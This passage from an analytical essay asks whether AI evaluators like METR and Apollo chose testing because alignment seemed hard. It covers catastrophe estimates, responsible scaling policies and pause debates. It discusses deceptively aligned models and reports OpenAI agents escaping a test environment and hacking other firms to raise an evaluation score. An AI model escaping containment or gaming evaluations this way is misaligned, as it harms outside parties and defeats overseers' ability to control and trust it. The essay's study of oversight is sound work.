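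Neither count measures how much alignment research was lost, because that depends on what each person would otherwise be doing. The field loses a student who would have gone into alignment, even if she never had a job in it, but not an experienced researcher who was about to quit anyway. Habryka said he had never meant technical researchers in particular. He thinks technical safety work is among the less valuable things an extra person can do, and was more concerned about organizers and communicators. Few organizers and communicators would have been doing alignment research, so their choice of METR is weak evidence about its prospects.

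Barnes's hiring rule may be more informative than either total. She would have less reason to avoid poaching from technical safety teams if she thought their work was futile, although she might also follow the rule to stay on good terms with them.

### Apollo and the British institute

In 2023, Apollo's founders gave a reason that combines both explanations. They argued that many routes to catastrophe pass through a model that appears aligned but isn't, and that detecting such deception in real models was the most important and most tractable step towards dealing with it. The first claim is about misalignment, so Apollo's purpose was closer to alignment from the start than METR's early tests of ability were. The second is about what a small team could get done. Calling detection the most tractable step ranks it above prevention, which might mean that the founders thought prevention was very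 hard, or only that they thought work on detection could start right away.

Apollo's later emphasis on market demand may not reflect a change of motive. In its 2026 statement, Apollo had to justify becoming a company, and demand is the natural justification for that. The founders had no such change to explain in 2023.

The British institute's founding mission was to minimize surprise to the United Kingdom and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Barnes told Filan something very similar the following year. Since a government department and a nonprofit whose founder came from alignment research shared this aim, it isn't much evidence of anyone's view of alignment. The institute's original plans included basic safety research alongside testing, so its founders don't seem to have thought of measurement as a substitute for alignment research.

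### Self-description as recruitment

Barnes ended her 2023 talk and both interviews by asking people to apply for jobs. In 2025 she said METR was shorter of talent than of money, though she also urged listeners with savings to donate soon. Most of her listeners already worried about AI, and some were presumably choosing between METR and an alignment team. Whatever her own motive for working on testing, she had good reason to tell them that the situation was urgent and that testing mattered. She also had some reason to be polite about alignment research, which many of them admired.

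Her remarks deserve more weight when they could discourage people from applying to METR, as when she told a large audience that evaluations aren't more important than everything else and then described neglected projects elsewhere. She wasn't recruiting in her 2026 reply, but she was answering people who doubted that METR had a coherent purpose, so she had a motive to make its history look steady. She volunteered that her memory might be misleading her, which makes the rest of the reply more believable.

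Barnes doesn't say in any of the four statements that she took up measurement because alignment research was unlikely to succeed. Her silence is some evidence that this wasn't her reason, because such views were acceptable in her circles. In the same 2026 exchange, the critic who had listed METR's staff expressed doubts about how much technical talent matters, dating them from when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, gave up on solving the full problem and Christiano stopped working on alignment theory. Barnes probably wasn't keeping quiet to protect METR's neutrality or its access to companies' models either, since she was willing to criticize those companies publicly even though she depends on them. She told 80,000 Hours that they were being "extremely irresponsible" by the standard of what a reasonable and well-coordinated society would do.

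## Leaders' catastrophe probabilities and what they chose to do

Barnes and other leaders have also talked about how likely a catastrophe is, and a very high estimate might reveal pessimism that their stated reasons leave out. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that it is a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and that nobody has a scientific way to calculate it. People also mean different things by doom, so readers need each author's definition to interpret the figure.

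### What four leaders have said

Paul Christiano published the most detailed figures in April 2023, when he ran the Alignment Research Center and METR was still a team inside it. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. That combined a 15% chance that systems built by people take over with a 7% chance that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that do.

Christiano also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks this down into 22% for AI takeover, 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. More than half of the 46% therefore comes from futures in which AI never takes over.

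Christiano warned readers not to rely on any of these numbers. He said they had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring to that one either.

When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he estimated a 4% chance of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over the next year and 15% over the next three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). The 15% matches one of his 2023 figures, but the earlier one had no deadline, so he has become much more worried about the near term. He gave two reasons, the recent pace of AI progress and "the continued difficulty of alignment", but didn't say how much each had changed his estimate.

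In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes said her usual answer on whether things broadly go well is "50/50", where going well means that humanity captures most of the value of the future. The interviewer had asked whether she thought the risk was about 30%, after she mentioned reducing it from 30% to 20% as an example of a modest goal. She said some of the bad half wouldn't be an obvious disaster for anyone alive today, because the world might go wrong gradually or get locked into a poor arrangement. But she thought a good part of it was war, catastrophe and AI taking over. She didn't give a separate figure for takeover.

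In May 2026 Barnes issued a public warning, which the mathematician Olle Häggström reproduced in *The situation we are in* (2026). She wanted to correct the assumption that experts must have AI under control, and she made four points:

- Developers are probably on track to build systems capable of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, quite possibly within a few years.
- The work is chaotic and rushed. Models regularly violate their users' intent, companies train on things they meant to avoid, and security probably isn't good enough to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models. Nobody is on top of these basics, let alone the question of how to align or control superhuman AI.
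- METR, other independent groups and the companies' own safety teams are badly short of resources. They can't build tests fast enough or carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request.
- A reasonable civilization would be going much more slowly.

Barnes's warning contains no probability. Her first point is about what the systems could do, not what they probably will do. Her complaint about the basics is mostly about how companies behave, and someone who thought alignment quite solvable could make the same complaint. Häggström wrote that he had been saying much the same for years, but that it carried far more weight coming from Barnes because she sees so much of what developers are doing. That is a good reason to believe her about the chaos, but a weaker reason to treat her as an authority on whether alignment research can succeed, which she hardly discussed.

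Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, told Prospect in late 2023 that "AI going wrong is a pretty strong motivation", but he gave no probability of catastrophe. The range of 10% to 25% in the same article, *Can we make AI safe*, came from the head of Anthropic.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the British institute, also hasn't given a probability of catastrophe, but he has said more about alignment. In June 2026, after leaving to cofound the alignment nonprofit Resolution, he told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that superintelligence might arrive in two to three years, though it could take 10 or 20. The leading companies plan to train models to have good character, use models to help supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thought this plan could work, but it seemed "very dicey" to him.

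He worries most that all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and that good behaviour may not carry over when they pass it. He gave the example of Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model from around 2022. His team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

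### Why the total doesn't measure difficulty

Irving's worry is directly about alignment difficulty, and it would be hard to recover from a single percentage. The reason is easier to see if the risk from misaligned AI is split into three parts:

risk = P(built) × P(unsolved | built) × P(not caught | unsolved)

The first part is the chance that developers build powerful AI. The next is the chance that alignment is still unsolved when they do (the vertical bar means "given that"). The last is the chance that, if alignment is unsolved, nobody catches the resulting failure in time to stop it.

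Suppose Anna and Ben both give a 90% chance that developers build powerful AI. Anna thinks alignment is hard and gives an 80% chance that it will still be unsolved, but she trusts companies and governments to catch most failures and gives only a 30% chance that they miss one. Her estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22%. Ben thinks researchers will probably solve alignment and gives only a 30% chance that they don't, but if they fail, he gives an 80% chance that nobody notices in time. His estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, also about 22%.

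Anna and Ben have good reason to choose different work. If testing lowered the chance of missing a failure by ten percentage points, Anna's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall by 7.2 points and Ben's by only 2.7. If research lowered the chance that alignment stays unsolved by ten points, Anna's would fall by 2.7 and Ben's by 7.2. The reasoning behind the difficulty explanation is therefore sound, because the more likely someone thinks alignment is to stay unsolved, the more they should expect catching failures to reduce the risk.

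But Ben might go into testing too. If he thought he could lower the chance of missing a failure by 30 points, because hardly anyone was working on testing, his estimate would fall by 8.1 points, more than the 7.2 he could get from research. He would then be an opportunity-driven evaluator, while Anna would be a difficulty-driven one. An observer who knew only that both had said 22% couldn't tell them apart.

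Irving recalled arguing about alignment with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, around 2018, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to generalize. Irving doubted it then and still does. Yet Amodei, the more optimistic of the two about alignment, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

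Christiano's 22% is also a poor guide to how hard he thought alignment was. In the discussion of his 2023 post, he said it was quite unclear how hard the problem is, and that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that it would be hard or easy to fix. He estimated that if nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, the chance of human-built systems taking over would be about 50% instead of 15%. Another participant put the chance of things going badly at 95% or more if society's response was inadequate. The two conditions aren't identical, and Christiano complained that "no effort" was hard to define, but he thought the gap between 50% and 95% reflected a real disagreement. He suggested that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures.

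That would raise 22% to 44%, a change about as large as the one Christiano said he might make from one day to the next without learning anything.

Christiano's reputation matches his remarks. One commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, who had followed the field since about 2010, recalled that for much of that time its two main thinkers were Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was pessimistic about alignment, and Christiano, who championed "relative alignment ease". Another commenter doubted that Christiano had played the optimist in public, but accepted the description of his role within the AI safety community. If this is right, METR developed under the more optimistic of the two. He sounds less optimistic now. In September 2026 he wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it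 without more robust alignment.

An estimate is even weaker evidence of motive if the person who gave it would have made the same choice with a much lower one. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of takeover would be too much risk to accept for getting the benefits of AI sooner. If a takeover had a 10% chance of causing extinction, she said, that would still be a lot of deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number is eight million. On this reasoning, measuring AI is worthwhile even if alignment is 99% likely to go well, so her 50% estimate may have had little to do with her decision to work on measurement.

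She also thinks much of the risk comes from ignorance. For model releases in 2025, she guessed that people could be 98% or 99% confident of avoiding catastrophe. Much higher confidence was hard to reach because capability test results, and ideas about what could go wrong, were so uncertain. Better measurement would reduce that uncertainty whether alignment turns out to be hard or easy.

### What other worried people estimate

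Evaluators' estimates might still be informative if they were much higher than everyone else's. The best available comparison is a February 2026 survey of attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders working on threats to humanity's survival. The organizers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

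These 59 people aren't a fair sample of AI experts. The organizers invited people who already worked on such risks, and those who agreed to publication may differ from those who didn't. One critic said the guest list favoured a circle of like-minded people who represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. Another listed five other schools of thought, including academic machine learning and the campaign for a pause, and an attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented. In a forecasting tournament that included subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 varied far more, from less than one in a million to 37% even after excluding the most extreme 5% at each end.

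Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was fairly likely and not necessarily bad. Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

The selected sample is still useful here, because the question is whether evaluators differ from other people who are already worried, and they don't seem to. Christiano's 22% for takeover is just below the survey's median. Barnes's 50% is at the 75th percentile, but she was answering a broader question, since humanity could miss most of the value of its future without going extinct or losing power. Her answer to the survey's question would presumably have been lower.

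Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and relations between the United States and China all ranked near the top. Respondents could have passed over technical research because they thought it already had its share of people and money, rather than because they had given up on alignment. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. People with short timelines also tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, although the relationship was weak. So the more worried respondents don't appear to have turned away from misalignment, though they could have wanted the extra money to go to testing.

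### Similar estimates, different jobs

People with comparable estimates have made very different choices. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which develops methods for controlling AI that might be misaligned, while Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and says Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

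| Person | Main work at the time | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Alignment theory, with an evaluation team | 22% | AI takeover, with no deadline |
| Barnes, 2025 | Evaluation | 50% | Humanity missing most of the value of its future |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Research on controlling AI | 35% | AI takeover within ten years |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Alignment research | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
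| Geoffrey Hinton | Public warnings, after a career in AI research | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Amodei, 2025 | Running an AI company | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

The alignment and control researchers aren't clearly more hopeful than the evaluators. Shlegeris's figure is higher than Christiano's even though it covers only ten years. It is also much higher than Hubinger's, though most of that gap may come from different definitions. Shlegeris mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have roughly a 25% chance of leading to extinction. A quarter of Shlegeris's 35% is about 9%, which is close to Hubinger's figure.

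Hubinger's case makes it harder to read a move into evaluation as a sign of despair. He thinks extinction is a serious possibility and that his own company doesn't know how to prevent it, and he has responded by working on alignment. He made his remarks in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports no probability from Coxon, but he and Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger, and Coxon left in protest while Hubinger was still running an alignment team.

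Similar estimates are common among people who build AI. Barnes recalled that many of her colleagues at OpenAI, if asked the right series of questions, would have given a 10% or 20% chance that their work would lead to killing all humans. She thought the figure "just wasn't really connecting" with what they did. If people can hold such an estimate and still build AI, the estimate is weak evidence of why someone else chose to test it.

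Even a real difference between evaluators and everyone else would be hard to detect with so few estimates. The survey's answers had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so the average of two randomly chosen respondents would typically miss the group's mean by about 17 points (24 divided by the square root of 2). By the usual rule of thumb, two evaluators would need to average nearly 70% before their pessimism stood out. Christiano and Barnes are far below that, and Hobbhahn and Irving haven't given numbers that could change this result. The published estimates therefore don't distinguish evaluators from other worried people in the field, and they are very weak evidence about evaluators' motives.

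Irving's explanation of his own career is more informative than any of the percentages. The profile *Geoffrey Irving* describes how, during eight years in industry, he saw alignment advance far more slowly than AI's abilities and concluded that companies couldn't easily put safety ahead of economic pressure. He decided that "in the absence of sufficient progress" he should turn to coordination, and he joined the British institute. This closely matches what the difficulty explanation predicts, and it is much more direct than anything Barnes has said about METR. But it explains a move into government more than a move into testing. Irving told Reed that he joined mainly because of policy, since a government institute is close to policymakers and other governments listen to it.

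## Thresholds or a pause

Irving turned from research to coordination, and the evaluation organizations' best-known plan for coordination is the responsible scaling policy (RSP). A developer with an RSP announces beforehand which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current protections, and what it will do if tests find them. When ARC Evals began promoting these policies in 2023, other people worried about AI wanted developers to stop immediately. The evaluators' arguments for preferring thresholds were mostly about politics, though the preference itself might suggest that they were fairly hopeful about alignment, since someone who doubts that researchers will solve it in time has an obvious reason to want an immediate stop.

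### How a responsible scaling policy works

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, published the idea in September 2023, just after Anthropic had adopted the first such policy. It credited Christiano with much of the design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter, who now works at METR, for help with the wording. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* lists five parts of a good policy:

- Limits: the test results that would show, or strongly suggest, that it is unsafe to keep increasing a model's abilities.
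- Protections: what the developer needs in place to contain the danger, such as security against theft.
- Evaluation: how the developer will notice early that a model is approaching a limit.
- Response: what it will do if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, including whether it will pause.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that it is keeping its promises, and how it may change them.

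One of ARC Evals' examples was a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. A developer would test whether its models could guide a user through the laboratory work. If one could, the developer would need to be confident that no user could get such help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If the developer couldn't keep users from getting help, it wouldn't deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

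The details of the tests determine how strict such a policy is. In a comment on Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Barnes described some details that her team had helped Anthropic draft. A model passes a task even if it succeeds only 10% of the time. Testers train the model on similar tasks, give it suitable tools, and then spend about $1,000 worth of computing on each task. These rules make it more likely that a developer will notice a dangerous ability before the model can use it reliably.

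ARC Evals wrote that RSPs are "intended to appeal to both" people who consider AI extremely dangerous and "seek things like moratoriums on AI development" and people who think "it's too early to worry". Both groups can support the same policy because they disagree only about what the tests will find. The first group expects the tests to find danger and bring development to a halt, while the second expects them to find nothing, so that development continues.

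ARC Evals designed the RSP proposal to attract people with opposite views, so an evaluator's support for RSPs is weak evidence of how hard that evaluator thinks alignment is.

One passage is closer to the explanation that organizations measure because alignment is hard. ARC Evals thought that if AI could cause human extinction or automate AI research, adequate protection might require major advances in the basic science of AI safety, and nobody could predict how long those would take. A developer might then commit to pausing indefinitely. But ARC Evals also suggested an exception for developers whose rivals were rushing ahead. After trying everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, such a developer might continue if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

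### The argument over a tenfold reduction

In October 2023 Christiano said he thought a long, global and effectively enforced pause, which also stopped production of some computing hardware, would reduce the risk by more than even very good RSPs could. He considered such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone. Chips would keep improving during it, so developers might catch up very quickly afterwards, and some development might move to countries with laxer rules.

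Christiano thought that very good RSPs, on the other hand, might cut the risk tenfold. His estimate assumed that governments would turn the policies into regulation and coordinate internationally, which he thought would be easier if companies adopted the policies early. He thought that even a tenfold cut would leave too much risk for anyone to call the result "responsible".

One commenter called the tenfold figure "wild" because so much depends on how hard alignment is. The commenter thought that even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years, and doubted that a few more years of effort would solve alignment. The commenter forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%.

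A simple formula shows where the two disagreed:

share of risk remaining = 1 − P(warning) × P(averted | warning)

Christiano said his tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe, assuming very good implementation. If that chance is 90% and a warning always leads people to avert the catastrophe, 10% of the risk remains. If a warning works only half the time, 55% remains. The commenter eventually settled on a reduction of about 1.25 times, which leaves 80% of the risk. With the same 90% chance of a warning, that means people would avert only about 22% of the catastrophes they were warned about.

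Christiano had several reasons to expect more than that. If alignment turned out to be extremely hard, very good RSPs would require a much longer pause. A world that had halted a $10 trillion industry for years would be taking the problem very seriously, and he estimated that low and high effort differed by a factor of about 1,000. Researchers could multiply their output again by using AI systems under extreme precautions. If they still couldn't solve alignment, he saw perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off for many more years, until other technologies or better institutions changed the situation.

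The commenter first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove about 5% of the risk, and later raised this to perhaps 20%. Another participant pointed out that regulation sometimes has very large effects, citing a Wikipedia figure that fatal workplace accidents are about 17 times rarer in the Netherlands than in the United States. Partly because of this, the commenter raised their estimate for very good RSPs from about 1.15 times to 1.25 times. They still called the difficulty of alignment their biggest disagreement.

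In this exchange, the person who thought alignment was harder had less faith in thresholds. Thresholds make most sense to people who think alignment can't be solved on the present schedule but could be with several more years. Barnes's early argument for an extra year roughly fits this view. Someone who thinks alignment is easy sees little need for thresholds, and someone who thinks it is extremely hard may doubt that stopping later will be enough. Strong support for thresholds therefore doesn't imply strong pessimism. This is only one exchange, but Christiano designed much of the policy, so his reasons are better evidence than a typical supporter's.

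### Why people who wanted a pause promoted thresholds

Barnes agreed with almost everything in Christiano's post. She thought continuing to develop AI was defensible for an individual company or country, but not sensible for the world as a whole. "If I personally ran the world", she wrote, she wouldn't build larger systems or let anyone download the current ones freely. She estimated a chance of perhaps one in a thousand that better tools and further training could overcome the main limitations of existing AI agents.

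So Barnes would have stopped development even though she thought existing systems were very probably safe. That position requires a low tolerance for risk, but not a strong view about whether alignment research would succeed.

Karnofsky's reasons were closer to the difficulty explanation. In 2023 he wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him. He thought adequate protection would need breakthroughs in alignment science whose timing nobody could predict, and that even decades of hard work might not be enough. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would lead to a partial one. For example, governments might limit large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, and progress would be extremely fast once the limits ended. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training models larger than existing ones, if the public broadly supported it, but not an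 executive order that the next president was likely to cancel.

Karnofsky favored responsible scaling policies (RSPs) partly because people who disagreed with him about the danger could support them too. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This conflict of interest is a reason to be careful with his case for a policy Anthropic had already adopted, but it hardly explains why he would say publicly that he wanted the world to pause.

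Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, thought the two proposals were nearly the same. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to put that condition into an RSP. He wanted developers to test first whether a model could take over if it tried. Once a model could, they would have to stop scaling until they understood its internal workings well enough to show that it wouldn't try. Such a policy could even lead to a complete stop, if its conditions were impossible to meet.

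The severity of that rule depends on how hard alignment is. In Habryka and Greenblatt's *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a written dialogue, Greenblatt said that researchers were quite unlikely to manage such a demonstration within five years. On that estimate, requiring one would be close to a ban. Someone who expected faster progress could support the same requirement and expect a short delay.

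### Critics who thought alignment was harder

The harshest critics accused supporters of hiding their beliefs. Connor Leahy and a co-author named only as Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but put far more public effort into endorsing RSPs than into saying so. As a result, they wrote, politicians heard that only a small minority wanted a stop. They attributed "the loudest silence" to Christiano.

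Calling this lying seems too strong. As one reader replied, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Christiano also wrote plainly, in a post published at about the same time, that an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world. But if evaluators did play down their wish for a pause to seem reasonable, their public support for thresholds in 2023 may not represent what they thought.

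ARC Evals revised its page on October 26, 2023, after readers complained. The revised page is much more cautious than the earlier wording in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*.

| September 2023 | After the October edits |
|---|---|
| RSPs are "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe | Good RSPs would reduce risk significantly compared with "business as usual", but voluntary commitments won't be sufficient |
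| RSPs are a "pragmatic middle ground" between wanting a moratorium and thinking worry premature | RSPs have "broad appeal" to both groups |
| Adopting an RSP "should be" a reliable sign that a developer will notice danger and react | Adopting one "should ideally be" such a sign |

ARC Evals explained in a footnote that readers had worried it would seem to recommend RSPs instead of regulation, or a conditional pause instead of an immediate, globally effective one. It added that its staff had different views on regulation and pauses. An observer therefore can't attribute a single position on a pause to the organization, let alone a single view of alignment that explains it.

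Other critics objected to the plan itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) expected the framework to do more harm than good by default and proposed starting from established risk management methods. A defender of an earlier open letter calling for a pause objected to making a stop depend on particular test results. The defender argued that developers should have to show outsiders that a larger model is safe before building it, because a company that decides for itself when to resume faces the same competitive pressure as before.

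Habryka's objection depended most directly on alignment being hard. He asked ARC Evals which protections would help against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over. He expected developers to choose some measures of misalignment, train their models until the scores looked good, and then scale up systems that had only learned to look safe. Another reader added that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

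Christiano and his main critics all took the danger seriously, but in these debates the critics tended to be more pessimistic about alignment. That pessimism seems to have pushed at least some people away from the evaluators' main policy, which is some evidence against the idea that pessimism was the usual reason for working on evaluations. Evaluators may still have been moderately pessimistic, doubting that researchers would solve alignment in time but trusting tests to show when to stop.

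### What became of the thresholds

Much of the 2023 plan went well at first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", and in May 2025 it introduced its level 3 protections, which include filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy's principles also helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union that require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

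But Anthropic gave up the hard commitments in the third version of its policy, published in February 2026. It gave three main reasons:

- Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
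- The political climate had become hostile to regulation, so governments were unlikely to impose the same limits on everyone.
- One company probably couldn't meet the requirements for the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and reports on the risk from its models every three to six months. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors continued.

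As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the old policy had also given Anthropic an incentive to underestimate danger, because declaring that a model had passed a high threshold would have meant very costly protections or even a pause. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that outsiders should do the measuring. That conclusion gives evaluators more work, but the reason for it doesn't depend on how hard alignment is.

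Painter's reaction is the clearest from an evaluator. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him calling the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks, because methods for assessing and reducing them were falling behind AI's abilities. He liked the public risk reports and safety goals, but worried that without clear thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The new system offers groups like METR work as outside reviewers, so he is slightly more likely to regret losing the thresholds if he cares about stopping dangerous development than if he mainly wants work for METR. Still, he was complaining that methods for judging and containing risk were developing too slowly, which would be a problem even if alignment were fairly easy.

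In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argued that the strategy of conditional commitments had failed. He said that companies and countries had either never made them or had come to regret them, and that nobody had developed tests clear enough to trigger a stop. He thought advocates should instead have told policymakers directly that AI was advancing too fast, and sought measures that would slow it immediately, such as making developers liable for harm or halting data center construction.

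Karnofsky agreed that political support had been much weaker than he had hoped. He thought this was an even bigger problem for people who had demanded an immediate pause, because he had seen almost no support for one. Testing for dangerous abilities and adding suitable protections had at least changed how companies behaved, and parts of this practice had become law. He also thought, with hindsight, that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original policy implied. It would have denied researchers many chances to study alignment in real systems while preventing almost no risk.

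One participant, probably Greenblatt, told Habryka that his perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine", but disagreed with important parts of his new argument. The remark refers to an earlier post in which the two had given their views, which fits Habryka and Greenblatt's 2023 dialogue. They had discussed whether Anthropic would ever define its level 4 tests and protections. Greenblatt put the chance at about 60% within two years, if Anthropic hadn't reached level 3 by then. Habryka feared that the policy would lead people to stop criticizing Anthropic and that the promised details would never appear. Anthropic reached level 3 within the two years, so the condition for Greenblatt's forecast wasn't met, but Anthropic's higher levels were still largely undefined when it dropped the commitments.

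Hubinger, too, now thinks people should expect less from RSPs, because his case for them had depended on governments turning them into regulation. Mowshowitz recalls that Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance Anthropic's commitments would one day force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by the spring of 2026 it stood at about 0%.

These people changed their minds about companies and governments, and none of them gave as a reason that alignment had turned out to be harder. The thresholds' failure is still a test of evaluators' motives. When the thresholds failed, an evaluator who measured mainly so that a test result would stop development should have looked for another way to stop it, while one who measured because the work was useful and in demand could have carried on.

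METR kept measuring, but with a different emphasis. According to another comment in the 2026 discussion, both METR and Apollo had moved away from conditional commitments at least a year earlier. Habryka replied that he was no longer sure how METR's work was supposed to help, although he appreciated that its staff had begun to speak more publicly and call directly for regulation. Continuing to measure is somewhat more likely if the opportunity explanation is true, but calling for regulation is somewhat more likely if the difficulty explanation is, so METR's response barely changes the odds.

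### The slowdown proposals of 2026

By July 2026 AI company leaders were themselves discussing a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. RSPs were supposed to bring about this kind of pause before the damage was done. Altman later said developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

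A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. Since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

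Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the next day. They included Kaplan, who had defended Anthropic's decision not to stop alone. His positions are consistent, because the letter doesn't ask any company to slow down by itself. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), OpenAI endorsed the general idea and accepted that the world may at some point need to control the pace of AI development.

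The list of signatories can't show where METR or Apollo stood. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 people who had signed at publication worked for companies building frontier models, and evaluation organizations don't build them. Some signatories do evaluate AI. Dawn Song, for example, cited her tests, in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software, as evidence of how fast abilities were advancing.

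Evaluators would support a letter like this one under either explanation. Leaders who think alignment needs more time would welcome any step towards slowing down. Leaders who see an opportunity in measurement would notice that nobody can control the speed of AI research without measuring it, and that the heads of their biggest customers supported the letter. In 2023, an evaluator who called for a pause risked annoying the companies that provided access to models. By July 2026, supporting the letter carried much less risk, so it would have revealed little about an evaluator's motive.

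| Proposal | What developers would do | Likely effect on testing groups |
|---|---|---|
| RSPs, 2023 | Keep building, test regularly, and stop if a model passes a limit before protections are ready | More work |
| Global pause, 2023 | Stop immediately, whatever tests find | Fewer new models to test |
| Anthropic's third RSP, 2026 | Publish safety goals and risk reports, with outside review in some cases | More work as reviewers |
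| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Nothing yet, while governments support work on ways to slow automated AI research | More work if those methods rely on tests |

An evaluator's views on the details of a slowdown would reveal more about why she chose measurement. If she chose it because alignment is hard, she should want the slowdown to begin without waiting for another alarming test result, whereas if she chose it for the opportunity, she should prefer slower releases with compulsory testing.

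Some organizations would also lose more than others by supporting a slowdown. Apollo could keep selling its monitoring tool, because companies would still use existing agents even if nobody trained new ones. It would lose less than a group that only tests new models, so its support would be weaker evidence. Staff at the British and American institutes work for governments and usually can't campaign for policies their governments haven't adopted, so this sign is hard to apply to them.

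The timing of Barnes's position makes it more informative than a signature would have been. She already wanted to stop scaling in 2023, and she warned publicly in May 2026, two months before the letter, so she can't have been following the companies' change of mind. This is good evidence that she really wants AI development to slow down. It is weaker evidence that she measures because alignment is hard, since her reason in 2023 was a small chance that existing models were more dangerous than they looked, and much of her 2026 warning was about how companies behave.

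## Which dangers evaluators test for

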